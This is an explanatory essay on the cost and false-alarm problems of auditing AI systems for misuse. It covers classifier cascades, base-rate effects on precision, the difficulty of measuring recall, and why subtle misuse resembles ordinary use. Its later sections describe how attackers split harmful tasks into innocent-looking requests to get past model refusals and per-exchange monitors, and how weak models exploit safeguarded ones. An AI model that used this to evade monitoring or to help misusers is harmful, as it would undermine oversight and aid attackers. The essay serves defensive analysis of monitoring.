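# Why auditing AI systems for subtle misuse is costly and prone to false alarms, and how this affects attackers and defenders

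## What is audited, and what counts as an error

Auditing an AI system for misuse means examining its inputs, outputs or training data for signs of harmful use. Companies audit this material as it arrives and again afterwards. Most of these systems are large language models, which answer questions, write text and computer code, and now carry out long tasks for users. Most of their use is ordinary, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers harmful operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, cut off between December 2025 and August 2026. These ranged from a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users to systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and some of the people behind them were probably working for states.

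Misuse is hard to find because harmful requests often look like ordinary ones. Auditors have to search a very large amount of innocent material for a small amount of harmful material, using tools that make mistakes. Whether attackers gain from this depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, so precise terms matter more than usual.

### Who audits, and what they examine

Model providers do most of the auditing, because prompts and outputs pass through their machines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with what was then the company's most capable model, describes a monitor that scans messages from both users and the model in all conversations. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also watches the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, for patterns that suggest harmful content is about to appear. OpenAI may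 also review entire accounts. When an account reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, it may undergo deeper automated review, and in certain cases staff examine it.

Businesses that build products on another company's model are in a more awkward position, because the provider sees one customer where there may be thousands of users. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so that one person's behaviour need not lead to enforcement against the whole application. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, emails the business when it has confirmed abuse. Except in severe or recurring cases, the business usually gets a chance to explain, or to fix the problem and prevent a repeat, so it does some of the policing itself.

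Some businesses also prevent the provider's staff from reading their prompts. Microsoft lets customers with highly confidential material apply to turn off both human review of their prompts and the storage of prompts for abuse review. It may still run automated checks on this traffic, but it warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Google lets customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for using models, request to opt out of abuse logging.

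Teams that assemble training data examine documents and records, with no user waiting for an answer. OpenAI reports that it filtered the datasets for GPT-6 Astra, in part to reduce personal information. Customers can also supply training data when they fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on their own example prompts and answers. Microsoft tests the resulting model for harmful responses and logs only whether it is fit to deploy. Because this test checks the model rather than the data, it can miss a bad record whose effect does not appear during the test.

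### Blocking during a conversation, and review afterwards

A classifier is an automated system that scores content for likely harm and flags it above a set score. Providers run classifiers during conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of the Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension, describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, or when the model produces something potentially harmful, and then block the response. The user may get a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a biology question that sets off Fable 5's classifier goes to Opus 5, a capable model that would be less help to somebody developing a weapon.

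All this has to happen quickly and on every exchange, meaning one prompt and the model's reply. Providers can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on every exchange and a more expensive one runs only on what the first flags. OpenAI's first tier is a fast model that checks only whether the content relates to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a specially trained reasoning model, which determines where it falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the high-risk part. A first-tier flag doesn't by itself indicate misuse, since a student revising for a biology exam could trigger one.

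Reviews done afterwards can use more evidence. Microsoft's abuse monitoring checks how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether recurring conduct, such as repeated attempts to bypass the safeguards, suggests intent. This is stateful monitoring, which means judging a user's requests together over time instead of one by one. Providers can do some of this live, but only once a history of requests has built up. When Microsoft's system finds a suspicious pattern, it may select a sample of the prompts and outputs for further review, by default by a language model. Employees step in when the automated review is not confident enough in a complicated case or is unavailable. At Anthropic, investigators study what a suspicious user was doing and how, ban the accounts involved, and use their findings to improve classifiers.

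Reviewing afterwards can come too late. One operator in Anthropic's September report, whom the company connects with Russian espionage, used Claude in a campaign that copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Banning an account cuts off access to the model but doesn't recover the stolen mail. Blocking can stop misuse before it does harm, but it requires an immediate decision, often based on little more than the conversation.

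### Overt and subtle misuse

When a user overtly asks a model to steal credentials, the purpose is clear, so the model's own training should lead it to refuse, and a classifier has plenty of evidence to flag the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses that example and also discusses a more ambiguous request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A program's owner can send this request to repair the program, and an intruder who has obtained the same program can send it to break into a system that runs it. The wording doesn't distinguish the two, and a correct answer would list the same flaws for both.

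Knowledge and tasks of this kind are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Subtle misuse is harmful use whose individual requests or records look legitimate. It need not be clever; the intruder in the example disguised nothing, except perhaps by writing "my". According to Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, namely who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the exchange may have neither piece of information.

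### The four outcomes of an alarm

For any item (an exchange, an account or a training record), the two facts to compare are whether the system raised an alarm and whether the item was misuse.

| | The item is misuse | The item is benign |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags it | True positive (TP): a catch | False positive (FP): a false alarm |
| The system does not flag it | False negative (FN): a miss | True negative (TN): correctly left alone |

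Three rates come out of this table, and much confusion about auditing comes from mixing them up.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is the share of misuse that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse, and it is the measure that matters most to someone reviewing alarms. Some researchers prefer the miss rate, which is one minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of how reliably language models spot misbehaviour by other models, reports the miss rate alongside a "false alarm rate", which is the same as the false-positive rate.

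Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all audited items that are truly misuse. The flag rate is the share that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. When misuse is much rarer than false alarms, the flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, so when misuse is rare, a classifier with excellent recall and a tiny false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms.

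The threshold is the score above which a classifier raises an alarm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, had their monitors rate the suspiciousness of an AI agent's conduct from 1 to 10 and flag it once the rating reached a chosen level. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. Pramod and colleagues treat the threshold as adjustable, to be set according to how many false alarms the human reviewers can handle.

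Precision is much easier to estimate than recall or prevalence. A provider can count its flags and estimate precision by having staff check a sample of them. To estimate recall or prevalence on live traffic, staff also have to review unflagged items, and if misuse is rare, they must read a very large number of innocent ones to find the cases that were missed. Anthropic's threat report can't be used for these estimates because the company says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

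Researchers therefore tend to measure recall on test sets where they already know the right answers. Pramod and colleagues built one from about 6,200 harmful and benign transcripts of AI agents at work. They avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful transcripts, which is higher in a benchmark designed to study misuse than in the real world. Instead, they report recall with false positives limited to 10% of benign transcripts.

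What counts as a false positive also depends on how "benign" is defined. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing code that exploits a flaw is high-risk dual use even when a professional does it in an authorised security test, and Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block it until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. That block is correct under Anthropic's policy but a false positive under the table above, because the tester meant no harm. Anthropic's post on biology safeguards defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope. A company that counts this way could widen the scope, refuse more innocent people and still report fewer false positives. Published rates from different companies are hard to compare because their scopes may differ.

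Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, and calls this range of requests the "safety margin". To let fewer harmful requests through, it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

Timing also complicates what counts as a catch. Suppose an AI agent sends a deceptive email, collects the passwords that come back and then mails the stolen data to the attacker. Conventional measures count an alarm after that last step as a catch, though it prevents nothing. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the overall goal. All 17 monitor configurations they tested located the harm poorly when the attacker had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking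 pieces, including some that did well on conventional measures. Recall may therefore overstate how well a monitor can block subtle misuse before the harm happens.

### The example service

A hypothetical service handles one billion exchanges a day, and one in a million of them is misuse. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

The last of these numbers has a real counterpart. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a cascade that defends models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. That figure includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, but if misuse is rare it is close to the false-positive rate. It is also far below the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allow, so the example does not depend on an unusually inaccurate classifier. The other three numbers are assumptions.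 The 90% is perhaps the most optimistic, since it is an average over all misuse, and a system that catches nearly every overt request may do much worse on subtle ones.

The offence-defence balance is what an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from military studies. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to computer security.

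For misuse of AI, the claim to be tested is that the attacker has the advantage, because auditing uses the defender's resources on every item, harmless or not, while the attacker may need only a few successes. For biological weapons, however, OpenAI's working assumption is that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across several steps. If so, getting one answer past one layer of defence would not be enough for the attacker to succeed.

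## Why most alarms are false when misuse is rare

The classifier in the example service wrongly flags only one benign exchange in 2,000 and misses one case of misuse in ten. Yet more than 99% of its alarms are false, because benign exchanges outnumber misuse by about a million to one. For every case of misuse, the classifier wrongly flags about 500 benign exchanges.

### Calculating precision

Bayes' rule gives precision in terms of prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Suppose a service handles $N$ exchanges a day.

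Of the $N$ exchanges, $\pi N$ are misuse. The classifier flags a share $r$ of these, which makes $r\pi N$ true alarms. The other $(1-\pi)N$ exchanges are benign, and the classifier flags a share $f$ of them, which makes $f(1-\pi)N$ false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

In the example service, 1,000 of the day's one billion exchanges are misuse, and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also raises about 500,000 false alarms on the 999,999,000 benign exchanges. Its precision is therefore 0.18%, or about one correct alarm in 557. A service a thousandth of the size would have the same precision, with 500 false alarms and about one correct alarm a day.

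The same rule is easier to use when written with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The last term, recall divided by the false-positive rate, is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the classifier is to flag an item of misuse than a benign one. For the example classifier, it is 0.9 divided by 0.0005, or 1,800, so an alarm is strong evidence of misuse. But the odds of misuse before an alarm are about 1 to a million, and multiplying them by 1,800 raises them to only about 1 to 556.

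*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, uses this relation to calculate the likelihood ratio a tool needs. If 1% of people will commit a violent offence, the ratio must be at least 99 for half or more of the tool's flags to be correct. At a prevalence of one in a million, the ratio must be about a million. To reach that ratio with its present recall, the example classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate more than 500-fold, to about nine in ten million benign exchanges.

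### Axelsson's analysis of computer intrusions

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare a condition is when judging a test result. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

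Axelsson was writing about software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of intruders. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, about as many users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. In his example, the computers produce a million audit records a day, and there are two attempted intrusions. Each leaves traces in ten records, an average he took from an earlier study of real intrusions. So 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000.

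With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a precision of 66%, so a third of the alarms are still false. If Axelsson's ten-record groups are treated as single events, the site has 100,000 events a day, and the officer gets two true alarms and one false alarm a day. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day and reduces precision to about 2%, even if the software misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits the usefulness of such software more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

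In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with the published test results of the time. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, and most of these looked for known attack patterns, but Axelsson left open how well they would perform outside the tests.

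The calculation depends on its assumptions, and Axelsson called the probabilities in it subjective. The rates also depend on whether the detector judges single records, groups of ten, or whole user accounts. But the example service is in a worse position than Axelsson's site because its misuse is 20 times rarer. Even if its classifier had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day alongside its 900 true ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

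### What changes the figure

The table below changes one input to the example service at a time. Recall can't rise tenfold from 90%, so the table shows perfect recall instead.

| Change | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 500,000 | 0.18% |
| Prevalence ten times higher (1 in 100,000) | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% |
| Prevalence ten times lower (1 in 10 million) | 90 | 500,000 | 0.018% |
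| False-positive rate ten times lower (0.005%) | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate ten times higher (0.5%) | 900 | 5,000,000 | 0.018% |
| Perfect recall (100%) | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.20% |
| Recall ten times lower (9%) | 90 | 500,000 | 0.018% |

When nearly all alarms are false, improving any of the three inputs by some factor raises precision by almost the same factor. Recall is already 90%, so raising it to 100% would increase precision by at most a ninth. The false-positive rate could in principle fall by a factor of ten, a hundred or more, and precision would rise almost in proportion until true alarms were no longer a small minority.

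Better recall is still worth having because it means 100 fewer missed cases a day, but it doesn't make the alarms more believable and may make them less so. If the provider reached perfect recall by lowering the threshold, and this doubled the false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision would drop to 0.1%.

When a provider drives away most of its misusers, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even though its classifier is as good as before.

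Real false-positive rates can be well above the one in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that an earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic. If the example service had a false-positive rate that high, it would produce 3.8 million false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 4,200 would be correct.

### Why test scores look so much better

Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because benchmarks contain a larger share of misuse than real traffic does. This difference also makes precision much higher on a test set than on real traffic.

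Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and other harms. The test set had 2,332 messages and conversations. Language models wrote all of them, and about half were harmful. On the English cases, the service flagged between 84.9% and 94.1% of the harmful ones and between 0% and 4.3% of the harmless ones, depending on the category of harm. Between 96% and 100% of its flags were correct, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

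Tuzhykov then estimated precision for a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, using the same recall and false-positive rates as before. Only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories that had any false positives: social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), bullying, and the recruitment of "money mules", who move stolen money for criminals.

These figures are rough. Tuzhykov made the harmless cases deliberately hard, for example by removing only the harmful part of a harmful message, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. But recall may be overstated, because it fell to 68% on a small group of cases written by a model family that had produced none of the others. The vendor also engaged the study's commercial sponsor, ImproveIT Solutions, for the work, but had no editorial control. These limitations don't change the basic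 point, because the drop in precision follows from the formula.

The example classifier would score very differently on a balanced test set and on the service's real traffic. On a test set that is half misuse, its precision would be 99.9%, its accuracy (the share of all items it judges correctly) 95%, and its F1 score 0.95. On real traffic, its F1 score would fall to 0.004, while its accuracy would rise to 99.95%. A classifier that never flags anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99.9999%, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 cases of misuse.

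Researchers rarely check how well their detectors would work if misuse were rarer than in their test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent or when an agent is behaving abnormally. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

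Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors, one of which had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of this detector's alarms would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

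Even a detector with a nearly perfect score on a test set can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98. With nine benign inputs for every attack, 89% of its alarms would be correct, but with 999, only 7% would be. If its error rates stayed the same at the example service's prevalence, about one alarm in 13,000 would be correct.

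Precision also depends on which benign items a test includes. At 2% prevalence, the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all chosen to resemble attacks. In Tuzhykov's test, the service flagged 5.8% of the harmless cases made by minimally editing harmful ones, but none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. A false-positive rate is an average over a particular mix of benign material, so a provider with a different mix will get a different rate.

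Test sets are more useful for comparing detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, notes that recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence, so a ranking of tools on a test set should also hold at lower prevalence. This works if the tools are ranked by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate at the threshold the provider will use, and if the test set's benign material is similar to the provider's.

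Accuracy averaged over many thresholds can mislead, because a provider with a billion exchanges a day can use only the strictest thresholds. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites an example from privacy research, where attacks meant to reveal whether a record was in a model's training data could look strong on average accuracy yet identify no records at realistic thresholds.

### Why the rates are hard to measure

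The formula needs three inputs, and a provider may not know any of them well. Before release, a team can estimate the false-positive rate by running the classifier on benign examples and counting the flags. When the rate is very low, this takes a lot of examples. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no flags in $n$ independent benign cases is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

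$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}\approx\frac{3}{f}$$

If a classifier flags none of $n$ benign cases, the team can be 95% confident that the classifier's false-positive rate is below $3/n$. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

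To show that a classifier meets Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000, a team would need to run it on about 300,000 benign cases without a flag. One flag would raise the requirement to about 474,000. The classifier would have to be considerably better than the standard to pass reliably, because one with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would get through 300,000 cases without a flag only 5% of the time.

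Most tests are much smaller. In three of Tuzhykov's categories, the service flagged no harmless English cases, but each category had fewer than 120 such cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate and 1% prevalence, only one flag in five would be correct. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged none of 825 benign sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, the example service would produce four million false alarms a day. The same detector did no better than chance on a second benchmark, so a rate measured on one kind of data may be useless for another.

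Tests of AI models themselves have the same problem. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers testers trying to tell whether a model produces harmful responses at a certain rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response change the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. Kaur recommends methods that separate the two cases more sharply, since adding more prompts of the same kind achieves so little.

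A provider can measure a classifier's false-positive rate much more easily once the classifier is in service. When misuse is rare, the share of exchanges flagged is close to the false-positive rate, and a busy service collects 300,000 exchanges in less than a minute. Outsiders don't have this traffic, so they have to rely on test sets or on what the provider publishes.

Recall remains difficult to measure, even for the provider. The example service misses 100 cases a day among about 999.5 million unflagged exchanges, or about one in ten million. A random sample would need about 30 million unflagged exchanges to contain three missed cases on average. If reviewers found three, the usual 95% interval would still range from about 20 to 290 missed cases a day, which puts recall between 75% and 98%.

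This assumes that the people reviewing the sample make no mistakes. If they wrongly judged just one benign exchange in 10,000 to be misuse, they would report 3,000 false findings along with the three real ones. Missed cases are ten times rarer in the exchanges they review than misuse was in the exchanges the classifier screened.

Planting known cases of misuse in the traffic avoids this, but it measures recall only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of, which may be easier to detect than the ones that get through.

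Prevalence is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose staff confirm 900 cases of misuse a day among the flagged exchanges. The daily total would be 1,000 cases if recall is 90%, but 10,000 if recall is 9%. The provider would see the same alarms and the same precision either way, so it couldn't determine the total from the flagged exchanges alone.

Counting flags doesn't solve this, because false alarms inflate the count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers when such conversations are rare. OpenAI put the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% in a given week, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. If the true share were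 0.07% and a measuring tool wrongly counted 0.05% of the other users, the reported share would be 0.12%. At the example service, where misuse makes up 0.0001% of exchanges, the same error rate would make misuse look about 500 times as common as it is.

### What a mostly false alarm is still worth

A classifier with a precision of 0.18% can still be useful if it narrows the search for misuse. Precision alone doesn't show how much it does so, which depends on how much more common misuse is among the flagged exchanges than among the rest.

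| Where staff look | Share that is misuse | Exchanges per case of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges | 0.18% | 557 |
| All exchanges | 0.0001% | 1 million |
| Unflagged exchanges | 0.00001% | 10 million |

The flagged exchanges make up 0.05% of the traffic and contain 90% of the misuse. Misuse is about 1,800 times as common in them as in traffic as a whole, and about 18,000 times as common as in the exchanges that the classifier let through. Staff would have to read about 1,700 flagged exchanges on average to find three cases, compared with three million exchanges chosen at random.

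Low precision can therefore come from a poor detector or from the rarity of what it is meant to detect, and these causes call for different responses. At a base rate of 2%, 4% of the flags from one model in *HALLMARK* were correct. That is more than 20 times the precision of the example classifier, but a flag from that model only doubles the chance that something is wrong. The example classifier is a far better detector despite its lower precision.

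A second classifier can then check the flagged exchanges, among which the prevalence of misuse is 0.18% instead of 0.0001%. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 810 true alarms and about 250 false ones, a precision of 76%. Real classifiers are unlikely to do so well, because both will often flag the same innocent but suspicious-looking exchanges. If both make exactly the same mistakes, the second check removes no false alarms.

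Designers of intrusion detection systems also had to decide what to do with weak alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and it calculates how long to wait before acting. Whether a provider should act on a weak alarm depends on what a false alarm costs and how much harm a missed case would do. The formula doesn't include either factor.

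The 90% recall and the enrichment of 1,800 calculated from it are averages over all misuse. If the classifier caught only 10% of subtle misuse, with the same false-positive rate, a flagged exchange would still be about 200 times as likely as a random one to be subtle misuse. The flags would therefore remain worth examining, but the classifier would clear nine in ten subtle cases.

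## Why subtle misuse resembles ordinary use

The text that a classifier scores often leaves out what makes a request harmful, such as who is asking, what they intend, or what they do with the answer. More training can help a classifier use the text better, but it can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain. Providers can look for the missing facts in a user's other requests, but then they have to keep those requests and know who sent them.

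### What the text leaves out

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives two real examples. Before setting off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Target shooters and people planning a party might ask the same things. In the other example, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Their letters could be identical to an honest applicant's, because the fraud was in the identity, which a classifier can't check.

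A user may ask a question out of curiosity and find a harmful use for the answer weeks later, or pass the answer to somebody who does. Nobody who read the original exchange could have recognised it as misuse, because the evidence didn't exist yet.

This puts a ceiling on recall. Suppose a share $s$ of misuse consists of requests that look exactly like ordinary traffic. The classifier will flag these only as often as it flags benign requests, at the false-positive rate $f$. Even if it catches every other case, its recall can't exceed

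$$(1-s)+sf$$

Since $f$ is tiny, the ceiling on recall is very close to $1-s$. If a fifth of the misuse at the example service were of this kind, recall could be at most about 80%. No classifier that judges one exchange at a time could then reach the 90% assumed in the example.

Dual-use requests resemble benign requests about the same subject, but not most other traffic. A provider can catch such misuse by flagging everyone who asks about the subject, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, but nearly everyone it flags is innocent. If one in 100 exchanges at the example service were about the subject, this approach would cause about 10 million false alarms a day, 20 times as many as before.

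### How far the scores overlap

Suppose a provider scores exchanges for signs of misuse. If the misuse is overt, its scores barely overlap with those of benign exchanges, and the provider can set a threshold between the two groups. If the misuse is subtle, the groups overlap, and wherever the provider sets the threshold, some benign exchanges will score above it and some misuse below it.

Researchers usually summarise the overlap with the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. Most of the area under it comes from thresholds far too loose for a large service, so a detector can have a respectable AUC but very low recall at the strict thresholds such a service needs.

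A simple model gives an idea of how low. Assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that misuse scores follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random misuse score and a random benign score then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

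$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\quad\text{so}\quad d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. To flag only a share $f$ of benign exchanges, the provider has to set the threshold at $t=\Phi^{-1}(1-f)$, which is 3.09 for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The share of misuse that scores above the threshold is then

$$\text{recall}=\Phi(d-t)$$

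With an AUC of 0.76, $d$ is 1.00, and recall is $\Phi(-2.09)$, or about 2%. The table gives the same calculation for other values, along with the false-positive rate the provider would have to accept to reach 90% recall.

| AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 0.71 | 1.1% | 69% |
| 0.76 | 1.8% | 61% |
| 0.86 | 5.9% | 40% |
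| 0.89 | 8.8% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 2.2% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1% |

A classifier with an AUC of 0.76 ranks a misuse case above a benign one about three times out of four, yet it would miss 98% of misuse at this threshold. At the example service's even stricter false-positive rate of 0.05%, the same classifier would catch about 11 of the day's 1,000 misuse cases and raise about 46,000 false alarms for each case it caught. To catch 90% of misuse at that false-positive rate, the service would need a classifier with an AUC of about 0.9994.

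Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Suppose a classifier scores 52% of misuse above every benign exchange but can't distinguish the other 48% from benign traffic. Its AUC is $0.52+0.48\times 0.5$, which is again 0.76, but its recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate is 52% instead of 2%. A provider might see something like this if some of the misuse on its system is overt and some is subtle.

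Recall can also be lower than the model predicts. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors built on different language models. The monitors using Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same AUC on divided tasks (0.943 and 0.946), but with false positives limited to 10%, the Mistral monitor caught 95% of the harmful transcripts and the Haiku monitor only 55%. Haiku gave each item a single whole-number score from 1 to 10, and a threshold of 9 flagged too many benign transcripts, so only a 10 could count as an alarm. The researchers ran Haiku on only a quarter of the transcripts, but the smaller sample can't explain such a large gap.

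### Harm spread over many requests

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to orchestrate intrusions. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers divided each multi-stage intrusion into many requests that looked plausible on their own, and maintained context between sessions. Anthropic stopped the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved, but it didn't specify how the attackers had distributed their work across accounts. The case therefore shows that a provider can act against a divided task once it has linked the activity to accounts, but it doesn't show how much one account's history would have revealed.

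Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to study this kind of misuse under controlled conditions, and have since revised it. They needed new questions because an attacker has no reason to disguise a question that a model doesn't refuse. Well-protected models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful. They kept a new question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused to give it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 biology questions. The researchers then added 15 cybersecurity questions.

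When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. A weak model without safeguards got 45% right by using GPT-5's answers to innocent-looking parts of each question. Blind guessing would score about 25% if each question has four options. The gains were smaller on cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them. They also shrank when the attacker's own model was stronger. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help. Dividing a task helps an attacker most when only models with safeguards have the capability the attacker needs.

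Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell the parts of refused questions from the parts of ordinary WMDP questions. They used Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open classifier from Meta, and compared these results with its results on overt jailbreak prompts.

| | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of divided tasks | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Overt jailbreak prompts | 0.71 | 0.89 |

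Under the normal assumption, even the trained classifier would catch only about 2% of the divided requests at a 0.1% false-positive rate, against about 9% of the jailbreak prompts. The researchers also mapped how a related Llama model internally represented each prompt. Most parts of divided tasks lay near the harmless questions, while jailbreak prompts lay closer to the refused ones.

These conditions favoured the defender because the training examples, a fifth of the data, came from the same attacking model as the test examples. A real provider wouldn't have such a close match. But the test was also unusually hard, because the "safe" prompts were themselves parts of questions about hazardous subjects. Ordinary traffic contains far more requests for things like recipes and holiday plans, which a classifier can easily clear, so the AUC on a real service would probably be higher. The false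 alarms would then fall mostly on the biologists and security staff whose questions resemble the harmful ones. Large providers also have better classifiers than this one. The AUCs therefore measure how hard the close cases are to classify, not how much misuse a provider misses.

### Judging a user's requests together

A provider can combine a user's requests when each one carries only weak evidence. Suppose the requests give independent evidence of equal strength. Averaging the scores of $n$ requests reduces random variation without changing the gap between harmful and innocent users, so $d$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Starting from an AUC of 0.76, 20 harmful requests would raise $d$ from 1.00 to 4.47. The provider could then catch more than 90% of users who make 20 harmful requests while flagging 0.1% of innocent users. An attacker who needs a lot of help, as OpenAI assumes is true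 for biological weapons, would also leave a lot of evidence.

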